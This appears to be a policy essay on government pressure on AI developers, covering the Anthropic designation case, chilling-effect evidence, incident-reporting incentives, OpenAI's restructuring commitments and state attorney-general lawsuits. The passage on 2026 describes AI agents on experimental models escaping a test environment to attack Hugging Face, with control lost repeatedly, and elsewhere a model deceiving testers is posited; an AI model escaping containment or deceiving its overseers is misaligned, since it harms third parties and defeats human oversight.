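The Pentagon had one decent reason for wanting to do more than decline to buy from Anthropic. Its contractors also build Claude into products they supply, and those products would still contain it. Lin thought that ordinary rules on barred subcontractors could deal with this, but the rule she quoted exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, and some uses of Claude might qualify. A ban on using Claude in work for the Pentagon would cover those uses too, without requiring contractors to give up Claude in the rest of their business or anyone to call Anthropic a threat.

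The distrust was also selective. The government conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. If opacity is the danger, every AI supplier presents it. Anthropic differed because it had refused a contract term and publicly explained why. The government may act on the refusal as a buyer, but the First Amendment forbids it to punish the explanation. A law that lets officials exclude a supplier for lack of "trust" makes it very easy for them to punish a company's speech while claiming to act on its refusal.

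### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent gives the other judges a ready alternative to the majority's reasoning.

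The government had appealed Lin's March injunction in the San Francisco case to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August judgment and the D.C. Circuit's September ruling can both stand for now because they concern different orders. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain under section 4713. Under Lin's judgment, agencies may not carry out the president's ban, and contractors may use Claude in work unrelated to the military.

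If the full court agrees with Henderson, it can decide the case on the statute without ruling on retaliation. Anthropic would win, and future suppliers would face a narrower law. But the only court that reviews section 4713 still would not have decided whether a secretary violates the First Amendment by citing a company's press statements in a security finding.

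## Measuring chilling effects

The rulings on Anthropic concern a company that kept speaking and went to court. A chilling effect mostly involves people who did neither, so court records are a poor way to measure it. Its size matters for choosing an enforcement tool, because a power that makes a few nervous firms more careful does much less harm than one that quiets most of an industry.

### Why chilling is hard to measure

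Chilling effects are hard to measure because they consist of speech that never happened. A developer that drops a critical blog post also has good reason to hide why. Researchers have to estimate how much people would have said without the threat, then subtract what they did say.

People's own accounts can overstate or understate a chilling effect. A group that raises money by describing itself as under attack may exaggerate its fear, and a company suing the government has a reason to do the same because it needs to show harm. But a frightened organisation may not answer a survey about fear, and a manager may describe a retreat made out of fear as ordinary strategy.

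Courts avoid most of these measurement problems because they ask whether the alleged retaliation would deter a person of ordinary firmness. The person suing doesn't have to have fallen silent, which is sensible, since otherwise only people who gave in could win. But a judge can apply this test without knowing how many people changed their behaviour or by how much, and a legislator weighing a new power needs to know both. The legal result can also differ from the real effect. An order that would deter an ordinary person may deter few others if its target is one stubborn company that nobody else identifies with, while mild scrutiny that no court would call retaliation may quiet thousands of small charities.

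### Before and after the Snowden revelations

Some of the most careful before-and-after studies concern surveillance. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about US monitoring of the internet, which gave researchers a clear date to work with. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney fitted one trend line before the revelations and another after them:

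**views = b0 + b1 × time + b2 × after + b3 × months since + error**

b0 is the starting level and b1 is the trend before June 2013. A sudden drop makes b2 negative, and a chill that keeps growing makes b3 negative.

Views fell at once by 995,085, more than 30% of the May total. The drop was just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers in two of the months because of fighting in Gaza. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15%, so the revelations could explain roughly ten percentage points of the drop. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) studied 282 Google search terms in eleven countries, and Penney cites its finding that searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by 5%.

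The evidence for a lasting chill is weaker. The long-term trend did not change significantly with the Hamas article included, but without it, a gain of 41,421 views a month turned into a loss of 26,092. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praised the method but noted that the study counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. Penney describes the figures for Wikipedia as a whole as covering all platforms, so part of the apparent long-term decline may be readers changing devices, though that gradual shift can't easily explain a sudden drop in a single month.

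Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint. Mild reluctance can evidently add up when millions of people share it. But a developer that stops commenting on AI policy gives up more than someone who skips an encyclopedia article, because it loses influence over rules that affect its business. The surveillance studies support the general claim that people change lawful behaviour without a personal threat, but they don't provide a percentage that applies to companies.

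Nobody has measured the effect of the Tea Party delays as carefully. RealClearMarkets' *Yes, IRS Harassment Blunted The Tea Party Ground Game* (2013) estimated that the movement could have brought Republicans 5 to 8.5 million more votes in 2012, but that estimate depends on the assumption that the movement would have kept growing at its 2009–2010 pace.

### Canada's audits of political activity

Canada's audits of charities are a closer parallel to political use of the tax system, because one government began them and the next published the results. In its 2012 budget, Stephen Harper's Conservative government gave the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) money to audit charities' political activities. Charities could campaign for changes in law or policy if they stayed out of party politics, but the CRA generally let them spend no more than 10% of their resources on such campaigning. The agency planned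 60 audits. Their budget grew from C$8 million, according to The Narwhal, to C$13.4 million, according to CTV News' *Liberals wind down controversial political audits of charitable groups*.

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government began winding the programme down in January 2016. According to *Minister of National Revenue Announces Winding Down of Political Activities Audit Program* (2016) by CCCC, an association of Christian charities, the CRA had by then completed 30 audits and decided to revoke the registration of five charities, in each case mainly for reasons other than politics. The CRA continued the 24 audits already under way and dropped the remaining six. The minister announced that the results showed "substantial compliance" with the rules on political activity (Canada Revenue Agency, 2016). The Liberals had an interest in that conclusion because they had promised to free charities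 from "political harassment". Two years earlier, CCCC had relayed the CRA's report of "serious issues of non-compliance" in some of the audits.

People disagreed about how the CRA chose which charities to audit. In a statement reproduced in Hilborn Charity eNews' *Separating Fact from Fiction*, the CRA said its charities directorate chose them without political direction. In *Right-leaning charities reporting zero "political" activity raises new questions*, the Broadbent Institute, a left-leaning think tank, alleged bias and called for an independent inquiry. For measuring a chill, the truth about selection matters less than what charities believed, because even fair audits can frighten people who think they are unfair.

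How much the charities gave up is much less clear than how much the audits cost. Gareth Kirkby, a former journalist, collected charities' accounts for a graduate thesis, and Global News' *Charities ‘muffled,’ ‘harassed’ by Canada Revenue Agency audits* reported that the charities had censored themselves. Deboisbriand, Austin and colleagues (2017), a panel appointed by the Liberal government, wrote in *Report of the Consultation Panel on the Political Activities of Charities* that many submissions described a pervasive "chill". Some charities had given up political work even though they were confident of passing an audit, because an audit was expensive and stressful whatever its result.

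The panel received 460 distinct submissions from people in the sector, and 167 people attended its meetings. These participants chose to take part, and many of them wanted looser rules. Their evidence makes it very likely that some charities went quiet, but it can't show whether that was 2% of them or 40%.

Official statistics don't help much in measuring chilling effects either. Only about 500 of Canada's 86,000 charities reported any political activity, according to Mondaq's *Political Activities*. If all 60 audits had come from that group, about one in eight of those charities would have been audited, so a charity could hope to lower its risk by reporting nothing. Several participants told the panel that under-reporting was rampant. A fall in reported activity could therefore mean that charities had stopped campaigning, or that they were still campaigning but describing it as something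 else.

The government suspended the remaining audits in May 2017, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Minister Lebouthillier welcomes the Panel Report on the public consultations* (2017). In July 2018 an Ontario judge ruled for Canada Without Poverty, a charity that the CRA had audited, and held that the limit on political activities violated freedom of expression. Parliament removed the limit on non-partisan advocacy later that year. The judge could strike down the rule based on its effect on one charity, without an estimate of how many others had stopped speaking out.

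### American nonprofits since 2025

Surveys of American nonprofits have found widespread fear but have not isolated its cause. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fearing Retaliation, Loss of Funding, Many Nonprofits Stay Quiet on Trump* (2025) reports that in February 2025, 63% of 340 communications staff feared government retaliation or loss of funding for their advocacy. That figure combines people worried about a cancelled grant with people worried about an investigation.

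Questions about what organisations did are more useful. For *A Sector in Crisis*, Buteau, Smith Arrillaga and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 400 nonprofit leaders in August and September 2025 and asked what they had done to reduce the risks from federal actions that year.

| Action | Share of nonprofits | Is it evidence of chilling? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed how they describe their work in public | 40% | Yes, if the meaning changed as well as the vocabulary |
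| Consulted lawyers | 32% | No, although it costs money |
| Moved their work away from certain areas | 15% | Yes, if fear and not lack of money was the reason |
| Switched from written to spoken communication | 14% | Partly; it also leaves researchers less to count |
| Reduced public communications generally | 13% | Yes, with the same caution about money |
| Took no action | 20% | No |

The survey supports a figure of 13% or one three times as high, depending on the definition. Nearly 70% of the same nonprofits had lost funding from at least one source, and a group that has laid off its press officer will publish less even if it isn't afraid. Ludden (2026), in *Survey warns that some nonprofits are in danger of closing*, describes the same mixture of lost funding and fear a year into the pressure, when the administration was holding up grants and threatening tax exemptions. Much of the fear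 came before any penalty. Gettysburg Connection's *America's nonprofit sector is pushing back against an 'authoritarian playbook'* reports that officials had by then carried out few of their threats against nonprofits, although the Justice Department had indicted the Southern Poverty Law Center in April.

Foundations are a cleaner test because their money comes mainly from endowments and donors. Only 9% of foundation leaders told Buteau and colleagues that they saw a significant risk to operating freely, yet some had already changed their public language. *Hiding In Plain Sight* (2025), by NCRP, a progressive group that monitors philanthropy, compared the home pages of 773 large foundations in March 2025 with archived versions from 2024. About one in twelve had removed or softened wording on subjects such as race and gender. More than half of these gave away less than $25 million a year,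 which NCRP takes to mean that they were too small for the first round of investigations the administration had announced. If fear was the reason, it had spread beyond the likely targets. But NCRP admits that it is guessing at motives, and suggests that some foundations wanted to protect the groups they fund, some welcomed an excuse to abandon a commitment, and some changes were coincidence.

ProPublica found a similar retreat in tax filings. More than 1,000 charities removed or weakened references to diversity and disadvantage in the mission statements they filed in 2025. About half of them reported no government funding, so fear of losing a federal grant can't easily explain their changes. However, three organisations said they had changed their wording before the 2024 election. ProPublica also didn't give the total number of filings or a figure for an ordinary year, so the count can't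 be turned into a rate.

The choice of starting date also affects the result. *The Retreat from DEI* tracked 67 terms across 3,612 archived pages from 13 large foundations. Among the nine with data for both 2023 and 2025, median use of these terms fell by about 40%. With so few foundations, a difference that large could arise by chance about 6% of the time. The study traces the reversal to legal pressure that began with the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on university admissions. Researchers who start their comparison in 2024 may attribute to the new administration a decline that had already begun.

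Low response rates can make a survey almost uninformative. For *Hide or Speak*, Maulbeck and Armey (2026) invited 233 foundations to take part and heard from 41, of which 40% had spoken publicly against the attacks on philanthropy. The share among all 233 would be 7% if every foundation that didn't answer had kept quiet, and 89% if all of them had spoken out. Maulbeck and Armey acknowledge that the climate they were studying may have discouraged some foundations from answering.

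Private funders can also pass a chill on to organisations that no official has contacted. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that nearly two-thirds of 408 nonprofit leaders had experienced or expected pressure from funders to change how they describe their work. AI safety groups that rely on a few large donors are particularly vulnerable to this pressure. The effect on donors is harder to establish. Bloomberg Government's *Tax-Exempts Worry Fresh Scrutiny Will Make Donors Flee* (2026) relays advocates' warnings that scrutiny will drive donors away, but public attacks can also bring in gifts from sympathisers. A fair test would compare donations to charities that officials have named with donations to similar charities they haven't.

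### The AI industry after the Anthropic designation

The evidence about AI companies is mostly testimony. At least 100 customers told Anthropic of their doubts, which is good evidence of commercial damage but doesn't show that anyone was afraid to speak.

Four technology trade associations told the D.C. Circuit in April 2026 that the consequences already included "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen". In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they said some members would need at least six months to replace Claude, and predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. The associations described the damage in general terms, and they represent companies with money at stake. Most of the costs would also follow from a justified exclusion, since contractors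 would still have to find and remove Claude. A company that left the federal market because it feared becoming the next target would be an example of chilling, but the associations offered that only as a prediction.

FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, argued more broadly in a brief with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and two other organisations that the designation would signal to business that the government punishes people who disagree with it. The groups' political range makes their criticism more credible, but their warning was also a prediction. Thirty-eight AI workers filed their own brief for Anthropic, which shows that some people in the industry were still willing to object in public. The number of colleagues who considered signing and decided against it would be more informative, but it isn't publicly known.

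When the D.C. Circuit panel declined to suspend the exclusion in April, it said that Anthropic "does not show that its speech has been chilled" during the lawsuit, MeriTalk reported. That was a fair response to the question before the judges, whether Anthropic needed urgent protection, because the company had been arguing its case loudly. But it is weak evidence about other companies. Anthropic had already been penalized and had little left to gain by keeping quiet, whereas a competitor could still hope to avoid a penalty.

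Measuring chilling effects therefore requires studying how competitors behave, and there is little evidence on that. Unnamed people told reporters in June that companies were afraid to press the White House. But trade associations with many members in the industry openly opposed the Pentagon in court. Some members may have been glad to let an association speak for them, but associations file such briefs in ordinary times too. In the Media Matters case, staff swore that they had dropped a particular story about the FTC. One statement that specific from an AI developer would be stronger evidence than many predictions. For now, it is reasonable to believe that some companies have become more cautious, but there is no basis for saying how many.

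### Will developers report fewer incidents?

Safety regulators learn much of what they know from developers, so a developer's silence about its own safety findings is especially harmful. A developer that finds its model deceiving testers, for example, can publish the finding, tell officials privately or keep it to itself.

Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer R in legal fees, delays and lost customers. Hiding it costs H if officials find out, and the chance of that is q. A developer that cares only about money will report when

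**R < q × H**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that hiding has a 0.2 chance of being discovered (q) and that a developer loses 40 if it is (H). The expected loss from hiding is then 8, so a developer that expects to lose 10 by reporting (R) stays silent. Officials could change its decision by raising H to 60, or by handling reports gently enough to lower R to 5. But a developer that has criticized the government may expect to lose 25 by reporting, and neither raising H to 60 nor modestly reducing the penalty for those who report would persuade it. Under political enforcement, officials would therefore lose information from critics first.

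The June export order and the FTC's October demands gave developers reason to worry. The June case began when Amazon described a flaw in Anthropic's product, so it did not involve a self-report. Its most direct lesson for developers may be to give outside testers less access or make them promise confidentiality.

Other evidence points the opposite way, since officials probably learned more from Anthropic and OpenAI through the commitments and disclosures that followed the June order. But the companies shared this information privately and under pressure, and a developer can tell the government more while telling the public less. Disclosure was also incomplete before the FTC's investigation, since the public hadn't known about some of the incidents that interested the agency.

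Aviation has dealt with the same problem for fifty years. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same mistake weeks earlier, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting system the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA, which can't punish pilots, has received the reports and removed the names. The FAA generally can't use a report against the person who sent it. When the FAA learns of a violation another way, it still waives the penalty if the violation was accidental, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot has a clean recent record. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents.

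Denmark's experience suggests that fear of punishment can keep many incidents from being reported. In 2001 it introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting in aviation, and reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year. Many of the new reports concerned minor events, and the new system also made reporting easier, so fear can't account for the whole increase. Even so, regulators clearly could have learned very little from the old figure.

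NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots would be difficult to copy for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are thousands of others, but only a few companies build the most capable models, so the details of an incident would often identify the developer. A company might also report a fault mainly to escape liability for a product it meant to keep selling. A narrower protection would stop officials from using the report itself as evidence but leave them free to act on anything they found independently.

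### Data that would settle the question

Researchers could start by using public records to count each developer's critical statements about federal policy, formal comments on proposed rules and lobbying reports before and after the Anthropic designation in March and the export order in June. The important comparison is between companies that depend heavily on federal contracts or permissions and companies that don't. If critical statements fell from 20 a month to 12 in the dependent group and from 20 to 18 in the other, the estimated chilling effect would be six statements a month, assuming the two groups' counts would otherwise have changed by the same amount. With so few developers, one company replacing its communications director could distort the result, so the study should also include cloud providers, suppliers and start-ups.

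There are enough employees for a list experiment, a survey technique that lets people admit something without revealing who did. Researchers give half the respondents, chosen at random, a list of harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half get the same list plus one more, such as "I dropped a public criticism of the government this year." If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of the second group have dropped a criticism. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, but with 41 respondents in total it would be too large for the estimate to be useful.

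Public incident reports don't show how many incidents occurred in total. An outside auditor with access to developers' internal logs could count incidents in confidence and publish only the share that companies had disclosed. If the logs contained 100 incidents a year both before and after an investigation, but disclosures fell from 30 to 15, that would be strong evidence of a chilling effect, particularly if developers outside the investigation did not show a similar drop. If the number of logged incidents also fell, the models may have become safer, or staff may have stopped recording incidents. The auditor could distinguish between these explanations by running the same tests on every new model and checking how many of the failures are logged.

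## State attorneys general

Every state has an attorney general, a chief legal officer who can sue companies under state law without federal approval. In the HPE merger case, a group of them exposed how the company had obtained its federal settlement. State attorneys general can use consumer-protection law against any AI developer, and they have an additional power over OpenAI because a charity controls it.

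### Who acts for a charity's beneficiaries

A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who waste its money, and the people it is supposed to help are usually too numerous or too loosely defined to sue. English law made the Crown's attorney general responsible for protecting these beneficiaries, and American states gave the same job to their own attorneys general. If directors use a charity's assets for some other purpose, the attorney general can ask a court to stop them, recover the money or remove them. Members of the public generally can't bring such a case.

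OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has authority, because state law covers charities from elsewhere that do business or hold assets in California.

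In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder with no control over the business. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings had already started a review and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. After she and California Attorney General Rob Bonta pressed the company, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in charge. The two attorneys general negotiated terms with OpenAI over the next few months and announced in October that they would not object to the revised plan.

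### What OpenAI promised

The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed a memorandum on October 27 that contains California's terms. Only the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. It keeps this power as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up.

When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can order changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.

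The foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a loss of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to examine the change at the foundation's expense. Senior executives must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and some of the foundation's directors must be available twice a year. Delaware obtained largely the same commitments.

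The memorandum is weakest on what happens after a breach. It sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco but sets no penalty, so Bonta would have to ask a judge to order compliance or sue under general charity law. The memorandum can end only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own. But a future attorney general who liked the company could agree to end it without a hearing or public notice.

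OpenAI also promised to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties, and the memorandum's preamble mentions jobs, office space and tax revenue. California Attorney General Bonta listed the promise among his achievements in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The promise has a reasonable legal purpose, since a charity that leaves the state is harder to supervise. But local jobs have little to do with benefiting humanity. The promise also became part of the final agreement, unlike HPE's unrelated offer of American investment.

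### Was it a good bargain?

The critics are divided. Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose authors include a former OpenAI employee, called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original plan in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It argued that the attorneys general could now enforce specific terms as well as the directors' general duties, and could intervene if the safety committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

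The campaign's main worry was that nearly the same people sit on the company's and the foundation's boards. A director who has approved a launch for the company may find it hard to oppose that launch for the foundation. The campaign also pointed out that two-thirds of shareholders can vote to remove company directors, though no more than a third of the board in any year, and that OpenAI hasn't published a document that defines some of the committee's powers. The foundation will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to prefer speed.

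According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity instead. Their precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. An independent charity would have no conflict of interest, but it probably couldn't stop a model. Whether Bonta and Jennings chose well therefore depends on whether the safety committee, which does have that power, ever uses it against the company's wishes. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee but that much depended on who was on it.

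A year later, critics graded the company in an *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI had met the requirement for a second director who serves only the foundation by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The report card also faults OpenAI for the committee's thin resources and says the memorandum requires proper staffing, but the memorandum contains no such requirement. It gives the committee authority but no staff or budget, so an attorney general who thought the committee too weak would have to argue that the directors had neglected their general duties.

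### What the two offices did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported in early November that Delaware had also served an investigative subpoena.

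On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued both OpenAI's foundation and the company. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents were escaping. According to the complaint, the company admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls unsafe.

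The attorney general brought the case under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and made no claim under charity law or the memorandum. One likely reason is that unfair competition law carries civil penalties and the memorandum does not. A nuisance claim can also cover harm to people who never bought anything from OpenAI, which ordinary deception law does not. But "public nuisance" can be interpreted so broadly that a different attorney general could try it against almost any AI product. The main safeguard is that an attorney general cannot impose anything on the company unless a judge agrees.

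The memorandum doesn't seem to have given Bonta the information he needed. It entitles his office to regular meetings and "timely information", yet he accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta called this obstruction. If he is right, quarterly meetings are a poor substitute for a legal duty to hand over incident records.

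OpenAI told Boone that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's objection deserves the same scrutiny as Anthropic's complaints about federal officials. The FTC sent demands to both companies over safety incidents, but Bonta has sued only OpenAI. He has grounds for treating OpenAI differently, including the scale of the Hugging Face attack and the alleged obstruction. His case would look worse if his office ignored another California developer with a comparable record.

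### Making published safety plans enforceable

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act legally require the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them. Developers can revise their plans, but they must comply with the version in force.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
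| Developers covered | Those with very large models and annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Grounds for a suit | Publishing no plan, breaking it, misleading statements about risk, or failing to report a serious incident | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who can seek a penalty | The attorney general | The attorney general |
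| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

These laws do well on most of the test for political misuse. The attorney general has to persuade a court before the developer pays anything, and the developer largely wrote the standard the court applies. Because every large developer must publish a plan, a company can't avoid liability by promising nothing, as it can under deception law. The penalties are also too small to frighten a large company into silence, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

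The fines may be too small to deter much. New York's legislature passed maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down. A developer that could earn tens of millions of dollars by launching a month early has little financial reason to fear a $1 million fine, unless a court counts each skipped test as a separate violation or customers take the finding seriously. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

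The wording of the plans matters as much as the penalty, because ambiguous wording gives an attorney general some choice about which reading to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own plan required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant only for models that could also act independently for long periods. A company that drafts its own rules has a reason to leave such ambiguities in.

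Favouritism is the more serious weakness. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the state has an interest in keeping AI companies happy. Employees can sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a danger, but neither they nor the public can sue to enforce a developer's safety plan. If the attorney general let a local company break its plan, New York could act under its own law once that takes effect, but everyone else would have to rely on more general statutes.

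### Washington's effort to displace state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considers too onerous. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so both statutes stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Congress had not overridden them by early December 2026. Duball noted in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that state and federal inquiries were intensifying just as companies began adopting Trump's self-regulatory framework.

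A federal law overriding state AI laws would probably not affect charity law, because charity law applies equally to museums and hospitals. OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware may therefore outlast SB 53, but they bind only one developer.

### Elected partisans

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, usually on a party ticket, and many attorneys general go on to run for higher office. Missouri's Josh Hawley and Eric Schmitt, both Republicans, became US senators, and the Democrats Maura Healey of Massachusetts and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania became governors. Elections make attorneys general answerable to the public, but they also create an incentive to sue organisations that voters dislike, because such lawsuits are good publicity.

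Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, announced an investigation of Media Matters in November 2023, the same day Elon Musk's X sued the group over its report about advertisements and antisemitic posts. Paxton said he wanted to protect the public from the "schemes of radical left-wing organizations". His office demanded internal documents under a Texas law against deceptive trade practices, although Media Matters is based in Washington, D.C. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, then also demanded documents and asked a state court to enforce the demand, on the theory that the group might have misled Missourians who gave it money.

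Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the Texas demand in April 2024 and Missouri's that August, finding in each case that Media Matters would probably prove retaliation for its journalism. Paxton argued that the group had suffered no injury, because only a court could force it to comply. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in May 2025 and upheld the order against Paxton. Missouri's case ended in a settlement. The rulings were preliminary, so no court finally decided either official's motive, but the judges had unusually direct evidence of it in the two men's public statements.

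A similar complaint arose in New Jersey the same month as Paxton's investigation. Matthew Platkin, a Democrat whom the governor had appointed as attorney general, subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, which runs centres that counsel pregnant women against abortion. He wanted to know whether it had misled clients and donors, and he asked for donors' names. He had earlier issued a consumer alert about such centres. First Choice sued in federal court, saying that he was targeting its views and that donors would be afraid to give. Lower courts told it to wait until a state court had ordered it to comply, but in spring 2026 the Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead.

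The Supreme Court did not decide whether Platkin had a political motive, and the public evidence of one is weaker than it was against Paxton. A centre that offers medical services can mislead patients in ways that consumer law ought to prevent. Still, each official disliked a nonprofit's message, used a law against deception and demanded the group's internal records. First Choice needed more than two years to establish only that a federal court would hear its case.

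The closest parallel to the power that state attorneys general hold over OpenAI is New York's case against the National Rifle Association (NRA), which also involved charity law. While campaigning for attorney general in 2018, Letitia James, a Democrat, called the NRA a "terrorist organization". Two years later she sued to dissolve it. In 2022 the judge dismissed her request for dissolution because the alleged wrongs had mostly harmed the NRA's own members and milder remedies were available. He also rejected the NRA's claim of retaliation because James had evidence of wrongdoing. In 2024 a jury found that the NRA's longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, had misspent its money, and ordered him to repay more than $4 million.

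James had a hostile motive but also a good case against the NRA, and a court kept only the sound claims. That outcome is reassuring, but the NRA could afford years of litigation. AI safety nonprofits are more exposed than OpenAI to this kind of action. Bailey's theory about misled donors would work just as well against a group that raises money nationally by warning about AI, and in principle an attorney general in any state where the group has donors could demand its files.

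### One office or fifty

OpenAI now faces attorneys general from both parties. By June 2026, days after the company had filed confidentially to go public, a coalition of 42 was investigating it (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Their subpoena ranged from advertising and health data to the design of OpenAI's models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Goddard's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026). Florida sued that month. On October 14, eight more states filed separate suits, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged users to harm themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) called the effort bipartisan, though Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that only Arizona's attorney general was not a Republican. Texas has sued both the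 company and Sam Altman personally, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

State attorneys general offer strong protection against favouritism. A White House that wanted to shield OpenAI could tell the FTC not to act, but it couldn't make Iowa or California hold back. State consumer cases can also cost far more than a fine under SB 53. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) compares the October suits with an $18 billion settlement that Meta had reached over children's safety.

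The same independence makes harassment harder to prevent. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each office independently has a 10% chance of pursuing a developer that has broken a commitment and a 2% chance of pursuing one that has kept it. If *q* is the chance that a single office acts, the chance that at least one of *n* offices acts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so both chances rise with the number of offices.

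| Offices with power to sue | Chance of a case if the developer breaks its commitment | Chance of a case if it keeps it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 8.0 points |
| 10 | 65.1% | 18.3% | 46.8 points |
| 20 | 87.8% | 33.2% | 54.6 points |
| 50 | 99.5% | 63.6% | 35.9 points |

In the deterrence formula, the gap between a guilty developer's chance of facing a case and a compliant developer's chance is what gives developers a reason to comply. The gap grows as the first offices are added, because a guilty developer can no longer count on one friendly official. Beyond about 20 offices it shrinks, because a guilty developer is already almost certain to face a case and each extra office mostly adds risk for compliant ones. If early judicial review cut the chance of an unjustified case from 2% to 0.5% per office, a compliant developer's risk across 50 offices would drop from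 63.6% to about 22%. The rulings for Media Matters and First Choice are therefore especially valuable where many officials hold the same power.

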